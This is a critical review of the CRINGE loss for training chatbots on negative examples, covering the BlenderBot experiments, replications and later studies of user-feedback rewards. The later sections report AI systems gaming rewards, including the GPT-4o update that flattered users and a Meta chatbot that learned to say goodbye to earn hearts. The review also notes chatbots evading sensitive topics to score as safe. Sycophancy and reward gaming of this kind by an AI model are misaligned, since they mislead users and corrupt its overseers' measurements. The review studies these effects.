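| Method | Safe replies | F1 | Non-contradictory replies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 59.4 | 15.9 | 79.3 | 18.0 |
| FUDGE | 62.8 | 15.4 | 88.0 | 16.3 |
| PACER | 73.1 | 15.5 | 91.5 | 17.7 |
| Reranker | 74.6 | 15.3 | 87.0 | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 16.5 | 92.3 | 18.0 |
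| Sigmoid | 94.7 | 16.5 | 93.8 | 18.9 |
| Director | 95.2 | 16.4 | 94.7 | 17.4 |
| Director, shared weights | 94.4 | 16.2 | 92.5 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5 | 16.5 | 95.3 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9 | 16.6 | 96.5 | 18.4 |

After one round, CRINGE cut the share of unsafe replies to 5.5%, compared with 13.3% for unlikelihood. This is the fairest comparison of the two losses, because both models were trained once on the same labelled data. Director did slightly better than one-round CRINGE, at 4.8%. A second round cut CRINGE's share to 0.1%, but only CRINGE had a second round. Unlikelihood could use the same loop unchanged, and Director could also be trained on the extra labelled responses. The gap between CRINGE's 0.1% and the other methods' results therefore reflects both the loss and the additional data.

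The data may be one reason the second round helped so much. Most of the dialogue in these safety datasets consists of single comments with no reply, so Arora and colleagues used each comment as both prompt and response. Adolphs and colleagues follow their set-up but don't mention this step. If they kept it, the first round mostly taught the model not to repeat an insult, and the second gave it many more examples of actual replies.

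F1 barely changed between methods, so none of them made the model much worse at ordinary conversation. But the F1 test uses friendly prompts, so it doesn't measure the quality of replies to toxic ones. Several of the printed CRINGE replies are interchangeable. The model answers one insult with "I'm sorry you feel that way. I hope you feel better soon", and another with the same first sentence followed by a question about pets. Arora and colleagues noticed that Director's safe replies could also be generic or less connected to the prompt, but thought this might be a good strategy.

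### One classifier labels and scores

Adolphs and colleagues used the same classifier to label the model's outputs between rounds and to score its replies at the end. Suppose this classifier misses a certain kind of sarcastic insult. In step 3 of the loop, it labels such replies good, and the second round trains the model to write more of them. It then marks them safe in the final test. The score can therefore rise even if the replies don't become safer, and using new test prompts doesn't prevent this.

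This most directly affects the step from 94.5% to 99.9%. One-round CRINGE, unlikelihood and Director learned from the labelled datasets without using the classifier. But Arora and colleagues trained the classifier on the same three datasets, so a mistake in the original labels could influence both a model and its score.

Using the evaluation classifier in a method doesn't guarantee a high score, however. Arora and colleagues' reranker used it to choose among candidate replies, and only 74.6% of the chosen replies passed. For the other quarter of prompts, every candidate must have failed. Two-round CRINGE scored 99.9%, which shows at least that training changed what the model writes, something reranking can't do.

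Adolphs and colleagues also checked the replies with Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit that had no part in the training. On the test prompts, it passed 77.2% of the plain model's replies, 93.8% of unlikelihood's, 97.5% of CRINGE's after one round and 99.9% after two. So the second round did more than exploit quirks of the original classifier. But Director scored 100.0%, and the gap between unlikelihood and one-round CRINGE was 3.7 percentage points, about half the 7.8 measured with the original classifier.

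The order was different on the validation prompts, where two-round CRINGE scored 99.6% and Director 97.7%. No other method's score changed by more than 1.5 points between the two sets of prompts, and Adolphs and colleagues don't explain why Director's changed more. The Perspective API scores support the claim that a second round of CRINGE makes replies safer, but they don't establish that CRINGE beats Director.

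Differences this close to 100% may also matter little to people. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared Perspective API's scores with human ratings and found that, after strong measures to reduce toxicity, most of the outputs the tool scored as likely toxic were false positives. If the same is true here, many of the 2.5% of replies that failed after one round were harmless, so removing them was less of an improvement than the figures suggest.

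Automatic tools can also miss unsafe replies. The plain model answered one obscene comment with "that's exactly what I was going to say", which contains no offensive word and is objectionable only because of what it agrees with. When Arora and colleagues asked people to judge 150 replies from each model alongside their prompts, they rated 107 of Director's replies (71%) and 54 of the plain model's (36%) as safe. On the full test set, the classifier had passed about 90% and 61%, respectively. Director came out safer by both measures, but people passed a much smaller share of replies from each model. Nobody ran this check on CRINGE, so its 99.9% is best used to rank it against similar models, not to estimate how often its replies are safe.

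The obvious remedy is to have people judge the outputs. Zheng and colleagues faced the same problem with Click, because one classifier both labelled its training samples and scored its results. They had three crowdworkers compare Click's replies with each competitor's on 100 prompts, and the crowdworkers also found Click's less toxic. The Perspective API check will soon be impossible to repeat, because the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its last day as 31 December 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research, so many other published results will become equally hard to repeat.

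### A less favourable test from outside Meta

Zheng and colleagues compared Click with CRINGE as a baseline, and CRINGE did much worse than in its original paper. They fine-tuned a 365-million-parameter BlenderBot model on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For each test prompt, they sampled 25 replies and counted the prompt as a failure if their classifier judged any of them toxic.

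| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic reply in 25 | Perplexity of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic replies only | 45.0% | 5.23 |
| Unlikelihood | 45.3% | 6.32 |
| CRINGE | 43.7% | 9.06 |
| Director | 16.4% | 7.93 |
| Click | 8.4% | 6.48 |

The first row, training on good examples alone, is a control that the 2022 paper lacked. Adding negative examples through CRINGE improved on this control by 1.3 percentage points, but was slightly worse on the validation prompts. CRINGE's replies were also the least fluent, measured by how well a larger chatbot predicted them.

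The measure is far harsher than the one Adolphs and colleagues used. If the 25 replies failed independently, a figure of 43.7% would mean that only about 2% of individual replies were toxic. Random sampling also produces more unusual text than the beam search in the original experiments, which looks for the most probable reply. A loss that makes bad replies less likely but not very rare could therefore do well in the original test and badly in this one. But the harsher measure doesn't explain why Director did so much better, because every method was tested the same way.

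Alpha may be part of the explanation. Zheng and colleagues tried only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for CRINGE and chose 0.2, while the smallest value in the original paper was 0.5. A larger alpha might have removed more toxicity, though it could also have reduced fluency further, especially as their training data contained about three toxic replies for every non-toxic one. They also appear to have run only one round of CRINGE. The test shows that one round can fail to help much when the data and settings change, but it doesn't refute the 2022 results.

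Zheng and colleagues tried a second round of their own method, Click, which compares the probabilities of whole good and bad replies. The share of failed prompts fell from 8.4% to 5.6%, but perplexity rose from 6.48 to 7.71 and the replies became slightly less varied. Both the benefit and the drawbacks of a second round therefore extend beyond CRINGE.

### Avoiding contradictions

For the second 2022 test, Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot 1 on DECODE, a dataset of dialogues in which people had marked whether the last reply contradicted something earlier. They mixed in Reddit conversations and general chat to preserve the model's other abilities. They then used a classifier trained on DECODE to judge the model's replies to unseen dialogues.

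After one round of CRINGE, 95.3% of replies were free of contradictions, compared with 92.3% for unlikelihood and 94.7% for Director. The second round raised this to 96.5%. Adolphs and colleagues call the second-round improvement significant but report no statistical test. They didn't check the results for this task with a second classifier or human judges, and they don't specify which classifier labelled the outputs between rounds. If it was also the one that scored the test, the second-round result has the same weakness as in the toxicity test.

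The F1 scores for the reranker, FUDGE and PACER are not directly comparable with the others. They come from Arora and colleagues, whose plain model had an F1 of 17.1, while Adolphs and colleagues' plain model had 18.0. PACER's 17.7 is therefore an improvement on its own plain model, although it looks like a loss in the table. Among the models that Adolphs and colleagues trained themselves, the sigmoid model had the highest F1, at 18.9, with 93.8% of replies free of contradictions. They found that the second round of CRINGE improved consistency but lowered F1 somewhat on the validation data, though F1 did not fall on the test data.

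A model can also avoid contradicting itself by saying less. In one dialogue, the chatbot has said it is in jail for stealing gum, and the user asks what it did the time before. After two rounds of training, CRINGE replies that it stole and got into trouble, then asks "What about you? What do you do?" In another, about a trip to Las Vegas, both CRINGE versions agree politely and change the subject to free time. These are a few selected examples, and the other models also change the subject. But the classifier scores an evasive reply as highly as a consistent one, and F1 on small talk is unlikely to penalise evasion.

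### Open-ended conversation

The third test is closest to ordinary user feedback, because the bad replies have no single fault in common. It uses a dataset called FITS, from *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers proposed tasks for a chatbot with internet access, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then talked to several chatbots about these tasks and marked each reply satisfactory or not. In the first batch of training conversations, just over half the replies were satisfactory. For some of the bad ones, the crowdworker also wrote a better answer.

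Adolphs and colleagues used BlenderBot 2, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot that writes a search query, reads the results and then replies. They trained only the part that replies. They measured the F1 of its replies against human-written answers to 3,503 messages, including 1,366 on topics that the training data did not cover.

| Method | F1, familiar topics (test) | F1, unseen topics | Average F1 | Average perplexity |
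|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2, no feedback | 14.7 | 15.3 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
| Reranker | 15.8 | 16.3 | 16.0 | n/a |
| Director | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| Director, shared weights | 17.2 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Unlikelihood | 16.8 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.5 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 18.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 10.8 |

The averages also include 684 validation messages. All the methods that learned from feedback improved on the original chatbot, but CRINGE beat unlikelihood by only 0.3 F1 points. If a reply and its reference answer total 30 words, one extra matching word raises that reply's F1 by 6.7 points, so a 0.3-point lead equals about one extra matching word per 22 replies. Unlikelihood was 0.1 points ahead on unseen topics and had the lowest perplexity.

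F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, as an example in the paper shows. The user asks about German shepherds, and the reference answer is "German shepherds are very smart and confident. They are alert and full of life." The unlikelihood model's reply describes "German shephards" as a great breed, "very intelligent and loyal". It shares seven of its fourteen words with the reference, mostly common words such as "are", "they" and "of", and has an F1 of 50%. It gets no credit for "intelligent" in place of "smart", or for the misspelled name of the breed. The one-round CRINGE model replies with questions about the dogs and scores about 16%, although a user might find either reply reasonable.

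Human ratings from Xu and colleagues confirm that F1 is a poor guide to small differences. They trained BlenderBot 2 with Director and, separately, on the crowdworkers' corrected answers. Director had the higher F1 on familiar topics, at 16.2 against 15.5, but people rated only 37.8% of its replies good, compared with 40.3% for the other model. A third version learned to imitate whichever of its own candidate replies a reward model scored highest, much as the CRINGE loop trains a model on its outputs labelled good. Its F1 fell below the original chatbot's, from 14.7 to 14.2, while its share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 36.4%. The best methods usually did well on both measures, but in both of these exceptions the F1 gap was larger than the one between CRINGE and unlikelihood.

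Adolphs and colleagues estimate the variation between runs by comparing the three best settings of each method, and find the results fairly stable. Because these runs use different settings, they don't show how much the results would vary if the same settings were repeated. CRINGE and unlikelihood seem to have performed about equally well on this dataset.

The second round did not improve the average F1. It raised the score on familiar topics from 17.5 to 18.0 and lowered it on unseen topics from 18.4 to 17.8. The model also became worse at predicting what a person would write. Its perplexity rose from 9.5 to 10.8, which is worse than before any training on feedback, and on unseen topics it rose from 9.6 to 11.6.

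Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting but leave the question open. Overfitting is plausible because step 2 reuses the original prompts, so the second round adds more of the model's own text on topics it has already trained on and nothing on new ones. A developer could generate responses to new prompts instead, since the classifier can label them without a reference answer, but the 2022 experiments didn't try this.

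Fresh conversations with people seem to avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues deployed models trained on their first batch of feedback, collected a second batch from the resulting conversations and used it to train Director on another search-based chatbot. F1 rose from 19.0 to 19.5 on familiar topics and from 20.9 to 21.5 on unseen ones. The second batch was nearly twice as large as the first, so the improvement may be due as much to the amount of data as to the new conversations. Still, scores on unseen topics fell in the second round of CRINGE, where the model responded only to old prompts and a classifier labelled the responses.

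## Training on feedback from a deployed chatbot

With BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues tried the CRINGE loss on feedback from the public, whereas the labels in the 2022 tests had come from crowdworkers and classifiers. Members of the public click when they choose to, disagree about what makes a good reply, and sometimes try to provoke the chatbot, so their clicks needed a lot of processing to work well as training data for the loss.

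### What users clicked

The feedback came from users of BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that can search the internet and keep notes on what a user has told it (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Users who gave a message a thumbs down saw a menu where they could mark it as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or bad for some other reason. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

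A safety classifier and a keyword list screened each reply, and the chatbot changed the subject if either flagged it. Most of the unsafe replies in the data are therefore ones that this screening missed.

Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on data from 5 August to 17 November 2022, which included 227,637 conversations and 2.8 million chatbot messages. 31% of users gave feedback at some point, but only about 2% of the chatbot's messages received a thumbs up and another 2% a thumbs down.

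They estimate that about 30% of users behaved adversarially or sent toxic messages. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of conversations met that definition. With a 1% cut-off, the share is 47%, so the estimate depends heavily on the definition. The amount of adversarial behaviour also depends on publicity, since a small trial before the launch, which recruited users through advertisements, had much less hostility and much less talk of divisive politics and of Meta itself.

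To check the clicks, three crowdworkers judged each of a sample of messages, and the majority decided whether it was good.

| User's reaction | Chatbot messages | Share that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
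| Thumbs down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Crowdworkers rated about 49% of disliked messages good (averaging the four thumbs-down rows, weighted by size), compared with 82.5% of messages without a reaction. A thumbs down is therefore informative, but a developer who used every disliked message as a negative example would be penalising a reply that crowdworkers considered good about half the time. A thumbs up is less informative, because the share of good messages is only seven percentage points higher among liked messages than among those without a reaction.

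Users' own judgements are also a reasonable standard, since users know what they wanted from the chatbot and crowdworkers reading the conversation later have to guess. Xu and colleagues take the high disagreement as a sign that conversation is hard to judge.

Users' feedback was not much less reliable in hostile conversations than in ordinary ones. Crowdworkers gave a good rating to 35.6% of the messages that users marked off topic in adversarial conversations and 38.8% in ordinary ones, so they agreed slightly more often with the adversarial users. For thumbs up, the gap was larger and in the opposite direction, with crowdworkers endorsing 80.9% of the liked messages in adversarial conversations and 91.7% in ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in hostile conversations was still genuine.

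### Filtering unreliable users

Some users give dishonest feedback, and one odd click isn't enough to identify them. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced filters that check all of a user's labels. Xu and colleagues used one of these filters.

1. Divide the feedback into several parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and have it predict the users' labels.
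3. For each user, calculate the share of labels that disagree with the predictions.
4. Discard all the feedback from any user whose share is above a chosen threshold.

If the threshold is 50% and eight of a user's ten clicks contradict the classifier, the filter drops all ten. This can remove feedback from careless or malicious users, but it would also remove feedback from honest users with unusual tastes.

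Ju and colleagues tested the filters on a benchmark they built from messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe. They assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and made half of the users "trolls". The table gives the error rate of a safety classifier trained on 200 of these messages. The middle column is for trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, and the last column is for trolls who wrote only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all safe.

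| Filter | Honest users only | Half reverse their labels | Half mark unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the trolls' data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The filter that Xu and colleagues describe drops suspicious users, and it reduced the error from 31% to 23%. Dropping individual labels as well reduced it to 12%, because many trolls also give some correct labels that are worth keeping. All three filters made the results in the last column worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages to contradict the trolls.

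The benchmark is small and its trolls are artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about real users. Filtering helped only slightly on BlenderBot 3's feedback.

### Building the reward model

Even honest clicks covered only about 4% of messages, so Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, a 400-million-parameter classifier, to predict whether people would call a message good or bad, and used it to label the rest. They report training it on 94,428 user reactions, fewer than the roughly 107,000 in the table above, and don't explain the difference. They also had 22,928 crowdworker labels, covering messages from both the chatbot and its users.

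| Training data | Good/bad accuracy | Safe/unsafe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| User feedback, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworker labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworker labels and filtered user feedback | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworker labels, user feedback and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

The good/bad test used only messages on which all three crowdworkers agreed. Accuracy on disputed messages was presumably lower.

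Crowdworker labels were far more useful per example than clicks. On the validation data, a model trained on 1,931 crowdworker labels reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for one trained on about 80,000 clicks. Training on both gave 83.8%. With ten times as many crowdworker labels, adding the clicks raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.9%.

This comparison favours the crowdworkers, though, because other crowdworkers supplied the test answers. It measures how well clicks predict crowdworkers' opinions, and users may want something different. Nobody tested how well the reward models predicted users' own reactions.

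For most of the later experiments, Xu and colleagues used the model in the last row of the table rather than the one that scored 89.2%. The model they chose was 1.7 points less accurate on good and bad replies but over ten points more accurate on unsafe ones.

### What the negatives added

In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 on different selections of the deployment data. They measured the share of its replies that the reward model labelled good and its F1 score against replies written by members of the research lab.

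| Data added to the original training | Reward-model score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets, with CRINGE | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All messages written by users | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All messages written by the chatbot | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Users' own thumbs up and down, with CRINGE | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Good and bad labels from a reward model trained only on user feedback, with CRINGE | 89.5% | 16.78 |
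| Good labels only, from the main reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Good and bad labels from the main reward model, with CRINGE | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, two rounds | 94.5% | 17.76 |

The text of the paper gives 90.4% for the two-round model, but this repeats the one-round score, and the paper's own table has 94.5%.

Applying CRINGE directly to users' clicks raised the reward-model score by 1.8 points and lowered F1 by 1.3, to the lowest value in the table. This fits the crowdworkers' check, since about half the replies it penalized would have been ones they considered good. The same clicks worked much better when Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on them and used it to label the data. The reward model can learn which kinds of reply tend to get a thumbs down, so that stray clicks have little effect on its labels. It can also label all 2.8 million chatbot messages, about 29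 times as many as users had rated.

Paid labels added surprisingly little at this stage. The reward model trained only on user feedback was clearly less accurate, but the chatbot it helped train scored 89.5%, compared with 90.4% for the chatbot trained with the main reward model. The main reward model calculated both scores, which if anything favours the second chatbot, because it was trained on that model's labels. The chatbots' F1 scores differed by 0.7 points.

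Comparing the two rows that differ only in the bad labels shows what the negative examples contributed. The 2022 tests lacked this comparison with training on good responses alone. The result depends on the metric. Adding the negatives raised the reward-model score only from 90.3% to 90.4%, so good replies account for nearly all of the 7.1-point gain over the baseline. For F1, good replies account for only 0.12 of the 0.96-point gain, and the negatives account for the other 0.84.

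An F1 gain of 0.84 equals about one extra matching word in every eight replies, if a reply and its reference together total 30 words. Xu and colleagues report one result for each configuration, with no repeated runs, so some of that difference may be due to chance. The negative examples probably helped a little, but most of the improvement measured by the reward model came from imitating good replies.

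They also didn't run a second round with only good labels, so the gain from 90.4% to 94.5% could come from the new good replies, the new bad ones or both. The reward model that labelled those replies also scored the result.

The other rows show that the choice of data mattered too. Training on everything users wrote made the chatbot worse, which is unsurprising because crowdworkers rated only 66% of those messages good. The public datasets, which contained their own good and bad examples, didn't help. Xu and colleagues suspect that these conversations were too different from real use. All the runs on deployment data started from a mixture that included these datasets, so even the run that used only good labels may have included some negative examples from them.

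Shuster and colleagues had expected to use Director, the model with a second output layer, in the next version of the chatbot. Xu and colleagues chose CRINGE instead, citing its results on the 2022 tests. None of the runs used another loss for the bad replies, so BlenderBot 3x provides no evidence on whether CRINGE handles public feedback better than Director or unlikelihood training.

### Unsafe replies made the model incoherent

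The model trained on good and bad labels was no safer than the original. In the most hostile conversations, 59.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2% for the original, even though the reward model was trained on safety datasets. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because the reward model's label combines safety with many other qualities, and because some replies labelled good may still have been unsafe.

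The obvious remedy was to find the chatbot's unsafe replies and add them as negative examples. To find them, Xu and colleagues used a new version of the safety classifier that had also been trained on labelled deployment data. On that data, its F1 was 98.4%, compared with 51.4% for the old version. F1 here combines the share of unsafe messages detected with the share of flagged messages that were unsafe. The comparison is biased against the old version, because its mistakes had determined which unsafe replies reached users. The new version did about as well as the old one on three public datasets, but fell from 86.2% to 78.7% on a fourth, in which crowdworkers had deliberately written messages that were hard to classify.

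Adding the unsafe replies as negatives lowered the reward-model score from 90.4% to 71.3% and F1 from 17.48 to 12.27. Safety in the most hostile conversations rose by five points, but only back to about the level of the original chatbot. Xu and colleagues read the output and found that the model too often wrote incoherent messages. They suggest that it had too few good examples of what to say about sensitive subjects, since the CRINGE loss taught it only what to avoid.

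The formulas for the loss make this explanation plausible. CRINGE penalises the ordinary words in an unsafe reply along with the harmful ones, and training on good replies to similar messages normally makes the ordinary words more likely again. In the chatbot's conversations as a whole, crowdworkers rated about five replies good for every one they rated bad, so there were plenty of good replies to counteract the penalty. If good replies are rare in the situations where unsafe ones occur, little counteracts the penalty there, and nothing teaches the model a complete sentence to use instead. The 2022 toxicity test had less of this problem, perhaps because its training data included safe dialogue as well as unsafe.

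Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding the missing good examples. The safety columns below show the share of replies that the new safety classifier judged safe, in conversations with no flagged messages and in the most hostile ones.

| Added to the model trained on good and bad labels | Reward-model score | F1 | Safe, calm conversations | Safe, most hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
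| Unsafe replies as negatives | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| One fixed safe reply as a positive | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied safe replies as positives | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied safe replies as positives, and as negatives in harmless contexts | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |
| The same, with unsafe replies as negatives | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 99.8% |

They first replaced each unsafe reply in the data with one fixed reply, which called the subject sensitive and proposed a change of topic. After training, the model gave this reply in harmless conversations too, and the reward-model score fell sharply to 39.7%.

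Next they varied the wording of the safe reply and made it mention the topic. If a user's last message was about a particular politician, for instance, the reply would name the politician before proposing a change of subject. This tied the reply more closely to its context and raised the score to 87.7%, but the model still used the safe reply too often.

The final step was to attach the same safe replies to harmless conversations and label them bad. The model now had examples of when to change the subject and when not to. The reward-model score returned to 90.4%, F1 regained most of what it had lost, and 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations were safe.

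This is the clearest benefit from negative examples in the BlenderBot 3x experiments, and the conditions suited the CRINGE loss. The model was already giving the unwanted reply often, so the penalty was large. It could also answer harmless messages, so the alternatives it sampled were usually reasonable. In the failed experiment, the model may have had no reasonable alternatives to sample.

Once training included the safe replies, the original unsafe negatives made almost no difference. Adding them back raised safety in the most hostile conversations by 0.2 points and F1 by 0.17, while lowering the reward-model score by 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues call this a slight further improvement, but the figures give about as much reason to leave the unsafe negatives out.

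A model can score high on safety by changing the subject whenever a conversation becomes heated, which leaves serious questions about sensitive topics unanswered. The table doesn't measure this drawback, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often their model changed the subject in this way.

### Three rounds on the full-size chatbot

Xu and colleagues then trained the 175-billion-parameter model for three rounds on the deployment data, labelled good or bad, and applied the CRINGE loss to the bad replies. This time crowdworkers judged the results by rating replies to a random sample of 213 conversations. The reward model had not trained on these conversations, and their earlier messages were safe.

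| Model | Good | Nonsensical | Off topic | Ignores last message | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| One round | 88.7% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Two rounds | 90.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Three rounds | 94.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. People judged the replies, so this is much stronger evidence than the reward-model scores for the smaller model. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of replies rated, but one error category makes up 0.2% of a model's replies, which is possible only if at least 400 were rated for that model. Even at that minimum, the total improvement of 9.1 points would be far larger than chance could easily explain. The gains from individual rounds, between 2.2 and 3.5 points, would be less certain.

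It is harder to tell what caused the improvement, because the labelling rules changed between rounds. In every round, Xu and colleagues combined the reward model with the new safety classifier and discarded replies labelled good if the user had sent unsafe messages. After studying the first round's errors, they added rules to catch repeated phrases, repeated characters and missing punctuation, which the reward model had missed. They also began accepting a good or bad label only if its probability was above 80%. Nonsensical replies became more common after the first round and fell below the original level only in the third. The new rules may have contributed to that drop, since they targeted related faults.

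The full-size experiments did not include a model trained only on good replies. BlenderBot 3 had not trained on any of the deployment data, so the comparison with it measures the combined effect of new conversations, better labels, repeated training and the CRINGE loss. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, good replies alone produced nearly the whole gain in the reward-model score, and the same could be true here. The project list of ParlAI, Meta's framework for dialogue research, gives a safer description, attributing the rise from 85.3% to 94.4% to training on the released data without mentioning the loss.

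The team also put the three-round model on the public website and compared it with BlenderBot 3, giving both the new safety classifier. Over 957 conversations in total, users gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of the new model's messages and 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's. They gave a thumbs down to 1.40% of the new model's messages and 1.63% of BlenderBot 3's.

These percentages are based on few clicks. If the conversations were as long as the earlier ones and split evenly between the models, each model sent about 5,800 messages. The new model would then have received roughly 200 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, and the old model 120 thumbs up and 95 thumbs down. The difference in thumbs down could easily be chance. The difference in thumbs up is less likely to be, though a few enthusiastic users could have supplied many of the clicks. Users marked the new model's messages as off topic less often, but as nonsensical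 or repetitive slightly more often, whereas crowdworkers had found fewer errors of both kinds.

### What users' ratings reward

BlenderBot 3x treats a user's rating mainly as a noisy version of a careful judgement, which filtering and a reward model can clean up. Later work on much larger services found that users also give higher ratings for qualities that make a reply more pleasant but no better. Averaging over users does not remove such a preference when most of them share it.

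The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers.

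OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and calls its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear from this episode how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The episode does show that standard checks can miss the problem. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

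A controlled experiment at Meta gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart (a "Love reaction"). They then used this reward, together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight given to the Love reward. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

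| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the models learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies while the user was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and became noticeably more cheerful. The 28% rise is small in absolute terms because only about one message in a thousand receives a heart.

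The reward model also penalised justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The training data contained no explicit negative feedback. Messages without a heart counted as negatives, although nearly all of them had received no reaction at all. Such labels are tolerable for a classifier that estimates probabilities, but these messages would be poor negative examples for CRINGE.

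The reward model worked much better for evaluating chatbots than for training them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn Love reactions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. A developer can use such a model to predict whether an update will displease users, even if training directly on its scores produces unwanted habits.

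Another group at Meta reached a similar view of thumbs up. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Jason Weston is again among the authors. They trained models to predict several kinds of user behaviour and found four reasons not to use them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning:

- Users often skip a useful clarifying question and give the thumbs up to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
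- Many thumbs up come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can score the type of conversation in place of the reply.
- The predictor pays too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues kept only two of these predictors, one for thumbs up and one for whether the user continues the conversation, and used them as additional scores when choosing good replies for the model to imitate. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. They also tried to predict thumbs down but left this out of the final process. They made this choice for one product, and they don't describe testing thumbs-down replies as negative examples.

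Their twelfth version also shows why a rising reward-model score should be checked against real users' behaviour. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

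Their reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 was about 73% accurate on that month's comparisons but only 56–58% accurate on the next three batches. Xu and colleagues added rules to their reward model between rounds but don't report retraining it, so its labels may have become less reliable as the chatbot's replies changed.

These biases could also reach a model through the CRINGE loss. If users like flattery and dislike being corrected, flattering replies become positive examples and some accurate corrections become negative ones. A more accurate reward model would reproduce these preferences more faithfully. Labels from crowdworkers, who weren't the people being flattered, may have protected BlenderBot 3x to some extent, but nobody tested it for sycophancy.

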